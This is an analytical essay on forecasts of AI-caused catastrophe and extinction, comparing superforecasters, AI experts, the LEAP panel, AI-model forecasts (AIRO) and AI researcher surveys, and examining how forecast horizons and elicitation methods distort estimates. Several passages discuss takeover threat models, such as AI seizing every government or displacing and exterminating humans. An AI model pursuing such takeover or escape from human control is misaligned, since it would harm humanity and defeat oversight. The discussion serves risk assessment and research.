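The extinction figures for 2100 are higher than the 0.225% and 2% given earlier for the same tournament because the earlier figures covered only the people who answered a follow-up survey.

### The tournament in 2022

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither changed the other's views much.

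Both groups thought AI was far more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than all of it, especially in the near term. For 2030, the superforecasters' estimate for such a catastrophe was a hundred times their estimate for extinction, but for 2100 it was less than six times as high.

The teams' written arguments help explain the gap. Skeptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from the great effort of reaching them. Others answered that an AI might need to succeed only once, perhaps with engineered diseases or an attack on supply chains. It might also wipe people out as a side effect of using up resources they need or cooling the planet. Side effects on that scale would require an AI with enormous industrial power, which is easier to imagine in 2090 than in 2030.

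Nuclear war is a useful comparison because the weapons already exist. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The 2030 figure is fifty times their figure for an AI catastrophe by that date, but the 2100 figure is less than twice the AI one. They thought nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it by 2100. Whether they considered nuclear war a greater risk than AI therefore depends on the date and the outcome.

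Participants still thought the problem important despite the low figures. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Participants also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Some pointed to the poor record of past predictions and doubted that larger models would keep improving. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. The figures for 2030 and 2050 depend most on when advanced AI arrives, so they are probably more out of date than those for 2100.

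### The LEAP experts in 2026

The LEAP experts give lower figures than the tournament's AI experts for all three dates. The two groups are made up of different people, so this doesn't show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026. The tournament had few AI experts, and its experts as a whole had unusually close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

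The two groups gave almost the same estimates for 2030, at 0.35% and 0.3%. But the tournament experts' forecasts covered more than eight years and the LEAP experts' about four and a half, so the newer estimate implies a higher risk per year.

LEAP also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. The experts gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so AI accounts for about half of each total. The tournament's superforecasters had given similar totals, 3.85% and 9.05%, but AI accounted for less than a quarter of theirs. These shares are rough because each is one median divided by another. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's share for its two scenarios, and the median was about 30% if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid.

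The panel considers far smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the general public 35%. The panel's superforecasters therefore don't consider every AI harm unlikely.

The timing is different too. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters give even odds that it comes by 2035. For the median expert, this means about 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. The average yearly risk is then nearly constant, at about 3.8% through 2035 and 3.9% from 2036 to 2050. That makes sense for a danger that needs no great advance in AI. The causes forecasters named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

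### Four AI models

AIRO, the project Harford described, uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). At its launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

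In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The main figure is the median of the four answers.

AIRO also forecasts much shorter periods than those in the table. On September 10, it put the chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months at 0.01%. It put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. AI accounts for less than half of the 2030 total, but about 70% of the 2050 total and 65% of the 2100 total. In a separate exercise, each model made its forecast assuming faster progress over the next six months than it predicted, and the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

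For 2050, the median of the four models' answers was 6%. Opus 5 gave the lowest answer, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median is the average of the other two answers, and neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore far below the other three models.

With so few models, replacing one can move the median a lot. If a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median for 2050 would fall from 6% to below 4%, though nothing in the world had changed. Harford's column gave less than 5% for 2050, perhaps because it used a different week's forecast.

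The launch post presents these forecasts alongside a 25% chance of "human extinction within the next few decades", which it attributes to Dario Amodei. But Amodei's 25%, quoted earlier, was the chance of things going "really, really badly", and he gave no date. The post therefore makes his estimate sound more alarming and more precise than it was.

### What the figures imply for each year

The average yearly risk between two dates comes from the same calculation as for Christiano's one-year and three-year figures.

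AIRO's forecasts leave a 99.53% chance of no AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 and a 94% chance of none by the end of 2050. For the twenty years from 2031 to 2050, the average yearly risk is

1 − (0.94 / 0.9953)^(1/20) = 0.29%

By the end of 2100 the chance of no AI catastrophe is 87.7%, so for the fifty years from 2051 to 2100 the average yearly risk is

1 − (0.877 / 0.94)^(1/50) = 0.14%

The same calculation gives the rest of the table. The first period starts at the end of October 2022 for the tournament, in June 2026 for LEAP and in September 2026 for AIRO.

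| Forecasters and outcome | Start to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Tournament AI experts, extinction | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Tournament superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Tournament AI experts, catastrophe | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe | 0.066% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
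| AIRO, catastrophe | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

The yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050 in every row except the superforecasters' risk of extinction, where it is almost five times higher after 2050 than in the two decades before. AIRO's yearly risk halves after 2050.

You would expect the rise after 2030 if most of the danger comes from AI that doesn't exist yet. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear catastrophe don't rise in the same way. They imply a risk of about 0.061% a year until 2030, 0.067% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.045% after that. AIRO's figures climb steeply even before 2031. The risk is only 0.01% in the first twelve months, so it has to average about 0.14% a year from then to the end of 2030, fourteen times as much.

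The fall in yearly risk after 2050 could mean that forecasters expect AI to become safer, or that they expect powerful AI to be less likely to arrive in any given year. The AGI dates that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from LEAP imply a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and another 40% between 2051 and 2100. The second period is about twice as long, so the average chance of arrival per year falls by about half. The yearly risk falls by only about a quarter, from 0.086% to 0.062%, so the LEAP figures are not evidence that the panel expects later AI to be safer.

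LEAP's peak also depends on a small difference in the 2050 median. If that median had been 1.5% instead of 2%, the yearly risk would have been 0.061% before 2050 and 0.072% after, a rise instead of a fall. People like round numbers such as 2% and 5%, so rounding could easily account for a difference of half a percentage point.

An average can also include a short period of high risk. AIRO's average of 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050 would give the same total risk as two years at 2.8% each and eighteen years with none.

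### A median curve may be nobody's curve

The median answers for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people, so a curve drawn through a group's medians can have a shape that no member of the group believes in. The next table shows an example with an invented group of three.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk, 2031–2050 | Yearly risk, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0.20% | 0.13% |
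| David | 3% | 4% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Emma | 3% | 10% | 20% | 0.37% | 0.24% |
| Median forecasts | 3% | 4% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.13% |

Clara, David and Emma all expect the yearly risk to fall after 2050, but the medians of their forecasts imply that it more than doubles.

This could have happened in the tournament. The superforecasters' medians imply a rising yearly risk of extinction, but perhaps few or no superforecasters expected the risk to rise. A better method is to calculate each person's yearly risks first and then take the median. Anyone can do this for the tournament because the individual answers are public.

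The medians are still informative. The superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, so at least half of them put the risk at or below that figure. When a group's median is low for 2030 and higher for 2100, it also shows that many of its members expect most of the danger after 2030. The medians are a doubtful guide to finer details of timing, such as whether a group expects more risk per year before or after 2050.

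### Why people disagree most about the nearest date

The AI experts in the tournament disagreed more about the chance of extinction by 2030 than by 2100, even though people know more about the near future. Their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, so the highest was roughly ten billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, their answers for 2100 spanned three orders of magnitude, from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

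The ratio between the two groups' medians also shrinks as the horizon lengthens. For extinction, the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

One reason is that disagreement about arrival dates matters more when the deadline is short. Suppose an optimist gives powerful AI a one-in-100,000 chance of arriving in time to cause extinction by 2030, and a 60% chance for 2100. A pessimist gives 20% and 95%. The optimist puts the risk of extinction after such an arrival at 1%, and the pessimist at 50%. For 2030, their estimates are 0.00001% and 10%, a millionfold difference. For 2100, they are 0.6% and 47.5%, a difference of about eighty times. The gap shrinks because they disagree much less about whether powerful AI will arrive in time, even though they still disagree as much about how dangerous it is.

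Because no probability can exceed 100%, an estimate for 2100 can be at most about eight times AIRO's 12.3%. An estimate for the next year can exceed AIRO's 0.01% by a much larger factor. Even if only one takeover in ten killed a tenth of humanity within that year, Christiano's 10% for a takeover would imply a 1% chance of catastrophe, a hundred times AIRO's figure.

Arrival dates can't fully explain the scatter, because the superforecasters' answers about nuclear extinction were also more scattered for 2030 than for 2100, even though nuclear weapons already exist. The difference was smaller than for AI. Some of the scatter probably arises because people struggle with tiny probabilities. Someone who is sure that extinction won't happen by 2030 might write 0.01%, 0.000001% or zero, and mean much the same by each. People get no practice in everyday life at telling a one-in-a-million chance from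 a one-in-a-billion chance. The 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses the difficulty of predicting very unlikely but very harmful events.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything in the past for forecasters to base its odds on past events. Without such a record, they have little to bring their estimates together, whatever the date. This may explain why estimates for 2100 also vary widely, but not why those for 2030 vary more.

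Forecasters disagree most about 2030 if the gap is measured in orders of magnitude, but most about 2100 if it is measured in percentage points. Forecasts of one in ten billion and one in a thousand are seven orders of magnitude apart but differ by only 0.1 percentage points, while the experts' answers for 2100 differ by almost a hundred percentage points. The disagreement about 2100 usually matters more for deciding how to act, because people who give 0.1% and people who give 90% would want very different laws. Those who give one in ten billion and one in a million for 2030 agree, in practice, that extinction by then is not worth planning for.

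### Do AI forecasters echo people?

AIRO's forecasts are close to those of the tournament's AI experts. The experts gave 0.35% for 2030, 5% for 2050 and 12% for 2100, and the models gave 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. The models may have reached similar conclusions independently, or they may have learned the experts' numbers, or arguments built around them, from their training data. They can also find published forecasts through web searches.

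*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides evidence that AI models repeat a common figure. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models a question from a survey of AI researchers about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question set no time limit. The models had no web access, and each answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered.

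The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Although the models come from 33 developers, their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the models' later training.

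Newer models' estimates were even closer to one another, but they weren't higher. A forecaster who expected AI to advance this much has no reason to raise an estimate when it does, so the lack of an increase doesn't show that the models' estimates aren't based on what AI can actually do.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Expensive models are usually more capable, so their estimates may reflect the danger more accurately. Or they may only reproduce more of what specialists have written, and specialists tend to be more worried than the public. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

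AIRO's medians are more than twice the LEAP experts' answers from only three months earlier, which were 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100, so its models aren't simply copying the latest survey. The four models' estimates for 2050 also differ by a factor of five, though all four can search the same web. Opus 5's 1.5% is close to the LEAP figure, while the other three are nearer to the tournament's experts. The spread may come less from differences in the models' information about AI than from how much weight each gives to different forecasters.

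Small weekly changes in AIRO's forecasts may also mean little. In Kauk's data, only about half of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings. The rest came from the same model giving different answers when asked again at the same setting. Averaging five answers made the results much more stable.

A forecast that echoes other people's forecasts could still be accurate if those people were right, but it would add little evidence of its own. Someone who starts with the tournament experts' 12% for 2100, sees AIRO's 12.3% and becomes more confident may be counting the same thirty experts twice. A simple check would be to block AIRO's models from reading other people's forecasts for a few weeks. If their figures changed a lot, the models had been using forecasts from their web searches as well as news. If the figures stayed the same, the models could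 still be repeating what they had learned in training, which only Kauk's more expensive test could rule out.

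## Why two groups split on 2100 but not on a thousand years

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament barely changed each other's minds about AI. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments, or that the tournament lacked people who could make the case well. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study's two groups gave risk estimates for this century that differed more than a hundredfold, but nearly agreed about the next thousand years.

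The organizers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to work out why, a method called adversarial collaboration. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put it above 10%. The organizers recruited most of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or through the wider effective altruism community.

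For eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics read essays on the case for worrying about AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release, not because of anything a skeptic said. By the end, each side could summarize the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

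### A collapse that lasts a million years

The study defined an existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break. During that time, either world output had to stay below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population had to stay below one million. One skeptic calculated that an economy that small would mean the death of at least 85% of people. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022.

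The main criticism of this definition is that it leaves out takeovers in which people survive. Suppose AI systems seize every government, run a booming economy and keep ten million people alive under their control. Humanity has lost its future, but this would not count as a catastrophe in the study because output and population are both far above the limits.

One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't lead to extinction, which they tentatively put at 10%. This person was no more hopeful that people would stay in control. The group's 20% therefore probably understates how likely its members thought a takeover was. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its definition of a takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad.

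### The thousand-year answers

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about longer periods and a wider range of harm. Their survey covered six bad outcomes, three of which were kinds of extinction: people use AI to kill everyone, AI does it intentionally, or AI does it by accident. In the fourth, AI cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level. In the last two, human well-being falls below 4 out of 10, either because people misuse AI (to run a global surveillance state, for example) or because AI does harm that nobody intended. People rate their own lives on this scale for the World Happiness Report, and the median country at the time, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.

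The table gives the median answers. The yearly risks are calculated from these medians with the method used for AIRO, treating each answer as the chance that the first bad outcome comes in that period.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics | Yearly risk, concerned | Yearly risk, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
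| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.035% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% | | |

The widely quoted totals of 40% and 30% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics, which nearly eliminates the ten-point gap. The two methods give different totals because medians of separate questions needn't add up to 100%. But at least three quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity a lower chance of escaping all six outcomes than the median skeptic did, so some disagreement remained.

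The two groups expect the risk to fall at different times. The concerned group put about 90% of its risk before 2100, while the skeptics put about a fifth of theirs there. From 2100 to 2200, the skeptics' yearly risk is about three times the concerned group's. During the debate, a concerned participant with the alias Pascal had guessed that his side thought this century unusually dangerous, while the skeptics expected roughly similar risk in each of the next few centuries.

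### From powerful AI to 2450

Both groups expected powerful AI, which the survey defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The organizers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

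The skeptics' median forecasts gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, but put the year it takes over from humans at least 350 years later. Rosenberg and colleagues called three skeptics to ask why. They said that some important tasks might still need people long after AI could do most of them, as happened with driving. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI needs some way to control physical resources. AI might also run short of useful training data. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but hardly anyone would use it, because of its cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

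The concerned participants expected AI to speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, doubted this because Google can already afford many more AI researchers but chooses not to hire them. Xander, a concerned participant, replied that talented people are hard to find and slow to train, while AIs doing the same research would cost a small fraction as much and soon surpass humans. Dean, another skeptic, answered that data centers and chip factories would still take years to build.

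Delays of this kind might add decades, but are unlikely to add 350 years. The skeptics' late date makes more sense if they also expect AI to remain a tool, or expect people and other AI systems to keep it under control. Some thought that humans and AI might gradually merge. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long gap among the topics that still need research.

Even an AI that had taken control might not kill everyone. Claire, a skeptic, compared humanity to ants, which people mostly leave alone. Pascal asked whether the skeptics would change their minds if AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint, another skeptic, said this would sway him. Pascal thought AI was unlikely to reach that point if it raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, which would multiply the economy by 66, but fairly likely to if it raised output by 30% a year, which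 would multiply the economy by about 2,600. If he is right, people who disagree about the speed of growth will also disagree about extinction by 2100, even if they agree about what a sufficiently powerful AI could do.

### A longer period or a broader outcome?

The thousand-year question differs from the 2100 question in outcome as well as date, because it also covers much milder harm. The study's other answers help separate the effects of these two differences. In the table, the outcome broadens from row to row, while the date stays at 2100 until the last row.

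| What AI causes | By | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Most of the convergence, measured as a ratio, comes from broadening the outcome. That lowers the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 167 to 4.6 with the date still at 2100, and the extra nine centuries lower it only to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the broader outcome widens the gap, and only the longer period narrows it. The horizon therefore matters, but it does not by itself explain how a 167-fold disagreement became near agreement.

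The survey didn't ask about extinction alone over a thousand years, so it doesn't show directly whether the two groups had the same outcomes in mind. Their answers for 2100 suggest they didn't. The skeptics' medians for the six outcomes add up to about 7.6%, of which low well-being accounts for 6.5 points, a halved population for 1 point and extinction for only 0.06. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, of which extinction accounts for 15.5 points. Although the groups give similar totals for 3023, the skeptics may be thinking mostly of low well-being and the concerned group mostly of mass death.

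The skeptics' thousand-year estimate for extinction could be anywhere from about 0.06%, if all their risk after 2100 came from misery and population loss, to about 22%, if all of it came from extinction. There are hints that it would rise above 0.06%. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2%, but on another platform he had given a 4% chance of extinction by 2200, without specifying the cause.

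The question about AI displacing humans best isolates the effect of the forecast horizon because the outcome stays the same. The typical concerned participant expected displacement by 2045 and the typical skeptic not until 2450, so they disagree about whether it will probably happen this century but agree that it will probably happen within a thousand years. Their probabilities for 3023 could still differ widely, for example 95% and 55%. Some participants didn't consider displacement a bad outcome, so these answers can't be used as estimates of doom.

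### People chosen because they disagreed

The organizers chose participants for their opposing views on AI risk this century, so the large gap for 2100 is partly a result of recruitment. Groups chosen this way will usually differ less on other questions, just as the tallest and shortest people in a town usually differ less in weight than in height. The gap would therefore probably be smaller on a looser question about a distant year, even if the extra time had no effect on the participants' thinking.

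Each group had only 11 people, so one or two different recruits could have noticeably moved its median. Most participants came from just two communities, superforecasters and people close to effective altruism, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general or the public think. Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less.

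The skeptics' 30% estimate for a thousand years came from a survey of 11 people. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists it alongside the 2022 tournament's extinction estimates, so a reader could easily think that the tournament's 88 superforecasters gave it.

### Slow change after 2023

The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the world, and reasoned that a more intelligent AI would put people in similar danger. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, so the concerned group had to rely on longer arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good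 forecasting records is a bad sign.

AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. In 2023, the skeptics gave a 20% chance that AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. The set included the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026.

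This weakens several of the skeptics' arguments, such as the claim that language models would need new conceptual breakthroughs to do more than match patterns. But the skeptics already thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, and in 2023 their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% even if AI solved one of those problems. Most of their optimism about this century came from what they expected to happen after powerful AI arrived.

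Suppose a skeptic expected powerful AI in 2075 and human displacement 375 years later, in 2450. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead and the delay stays the same, displacement moves to 2405, still long after 2100. The skeptic would have reason to worry much more about this century only if the delay also shrank. The delay might shrink if AI speeds up its own development, as the concerned group expected, but a mathematical proof is weak evidence about how quickly AI could gain control of factories, armies and governments.

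## How people answer when only the period changes

The skeptics and the concerned group differed over outcomes as well as dates, so we can't tell from their answers how much the period alone matters. To test that, researchers have to ask random groups the same question and change only the period. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, did this in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues the year before.

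*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which respondents gave the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each respondent saw one of three wordings of the question. The last column comes from the paper's journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
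|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

With the time limit, the median was still 5% and the mean was 1.8 percentage points lower, a gap that chance could explain. The standard deviations were 23 points among 1,321 answers and 22.2 points among 655, so the standard error of the difference is √(23²/1,321 + 22.2²/655) = 1.1 points. Two random groups with identical views would often differ by 1 or 2 points.

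The last column is better evidence that some respondents noticed the limit. The share who gave at least 10% fell by 6 points, with a standard error of 2.4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only 1% or 2% of the time. The median can stay the same even when quite a few people drop from 10% to 5%.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but apparently hadn't published the results by early December 2026. AlexChalk asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Katja Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon.

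### Did they ignore the period?

Most respondents may have a general sense of how dangerous AI is and report it whatever period the question mentions, or they may think nearly all the risk falls within a century. Going by the means, about 89% of the risk does (14.4 / 16.2).

The survey's forecasts of AI progress give some support to the idea that the risk comes early. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. If a catastrophe usually followed within a few decades, little of the risk would be left after 2123. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition* finds it "far-fetched that much of the risk is over 100 years away", though logically possible.

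But AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. If the danger starts then, nearly half of it would fall outside a 100-year limit, and the two wordings should have produced very different answers. Grace and colleagues don't know why two such similar achievements got dates 69 years apart. Until someone explains the gap, we can't use the forecasts to determine what respondents meant by 5%.

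The wording about human inability to control AI is another reason for caution. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the mean for this wording should have been no higher than the mean for AI advances in general. It was 3.2 points higher, with a standard error of 1.2. If naming a cause can wrongly raise the average by 3 points, a fall of 1.8 points is a poor measure of how much risk researchers see after 2123.

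The hundred-year limit was also a weak test, because people who ignore the limit and people who expect the danger soon would both give about the same answer with and without it. A ten-year limit would have separated the two groups, but AI Impacts didn't ask about one. Respondents who ignored the period would still have said 5%, while those who expected human-level AI around 2047 should have said much less.

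This affects how people can quote the survey. AI Impacts reasons in its *FAQ* that if researchers put the chance at 5% within a century, they must put it at 5% or more for all time. The logic is right, but if respondents ignored the period, their 5% is a vague estimate of AI danger in general, and a headline about "a 5% chance of extinction this century" would add a deadline they never considered.

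### Answers that fall as the period grows

Grace and colleagues found that 196 respondents, about 7%, gave lower probabilities for longer periods, even though extending the period can't make an event less likely. These answers were about when AI would gain certain abilities, such as folding laundry. Respondents couldn't make this mistake on the extinction question because each saw only one period.

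For the questions about abilities, half of the respondents gave a probability for each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Some may have taken "within 20 years" to mean "between 10 and 20 years from now". Someone who read the question that way and wrote 50%, 30% and 20% would have meant cumulative probabilities of 50%, 80% and 100%. Seven of the 196 gave sets of answers that added up to exactly 100%, which fits this explanation. The researchers treated falling probabilities as errors and removed them.

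Answers that fall as the period gets longer are easy to spot. Someone who writes 30% for all three periods may have ignored the dates, but a check for falling answers won't catch this.

The other half of the respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups were giving points on the same curve, so their answers should agree. For AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the group that gave probabilities for set years put a 50% chance at 34 years, while the group that gave years for set probabilities put it at 17.

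An estimate of doom could shift just as much. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 50% chance within 17 years implies a 33% chance within ten, while a 50% chance within 34 years implies 18% within ten. So asking "In what year does the risk reach 10%?" may well lead people to give higher estimates of near-term risk than asking "What is the risk by 2035?" Grace and colleagues don't know which version gives more accurate answers, so they gave both equal weight.

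### Three months or six

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test from Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Researchers asked some people how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

At a constant risk, 15% over three months becomes 28% over six (1 − 0.85²), so the superforecasters came close. The ordinary forecasters' 40% would become 64%, but they gave 41%. Taken literally, their answers mean that the risk to Assad fell from 40% in the first three months to only 1.7% in the next three (1 − 0.59 / 0.60). Such a sudden drop is hard to explain, so most of them had probably ignored the deadline.

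There are reasons to expect most of the danger from AI within a certain period, so similar answers for different horizons are harder to interpret than they were for Assad. The test gives some grounds for trusting superforecasters more than other people on how risk changes with the horizon. It provides much less evidence about whether their overall risk estimates are right, and results over six months may not hold over a century.

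Members of the public do give different answers for different periods when they answer in words and the periods are far apart. In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely" within ten years, but only 46% said the same about extinction within fifty years.

### Parts that add up to more than the whole

When people divide a long period into shorter ones and judge each separately, their probabilities often add up to more than they should. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues showed this with physicians in 1995. They described a hospital patient and asked each physician for the probability of just one of four outcomes: the patient would die during this stay, leave the hospital but die within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Exactly one of these has to happen, so the average answers should total 100%. They were 14%, 26%, 55%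 and 69%, which total 164%.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had proposed an explanation called support theory. People judge how likely something is by the reasons they can think of, and a specific description brings more reasons to mind. A physician asked about a death between one and ten years from now thinks of ways it could happen then, but people asked about a long stretch of time don't go through it piece by piece. The same thing may have happened in the AI Impacts survey, where "human inability to control" AI is more specific than "future AI advances".

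A forecaster who gives each of the next ten decades a 2% risk of doom implies an 18% risk for the century (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Asked about the century as a whole, the same person might say 5%, or about 0.5% per decade. A long-run estimate built from many short periods may therefore be too high. Carlsmith's chain of premises may instead produce an estimate that is too low.

When people ignore a deadline or judge periods one at a time, they rate short periods as too dangerous compared with long ones. If someone converts a decade estimate with this bias into a century estimate, the result will exaggerate the risk for the century.

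### From 2% to one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it kept the period the same and changed how people gave their answers. Alongside the 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Some accounts mistakenly compare the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

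The new answers are lower by a factor of 750,000 for all causes and 600,000 for AI, and they are hard to believe as considered opinions. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for natural risks alone is 1,500 times the graduates' figure for all causes combined. But a person who can move from 5% to 1 in 15 million didn't firmly believe the 5% either.

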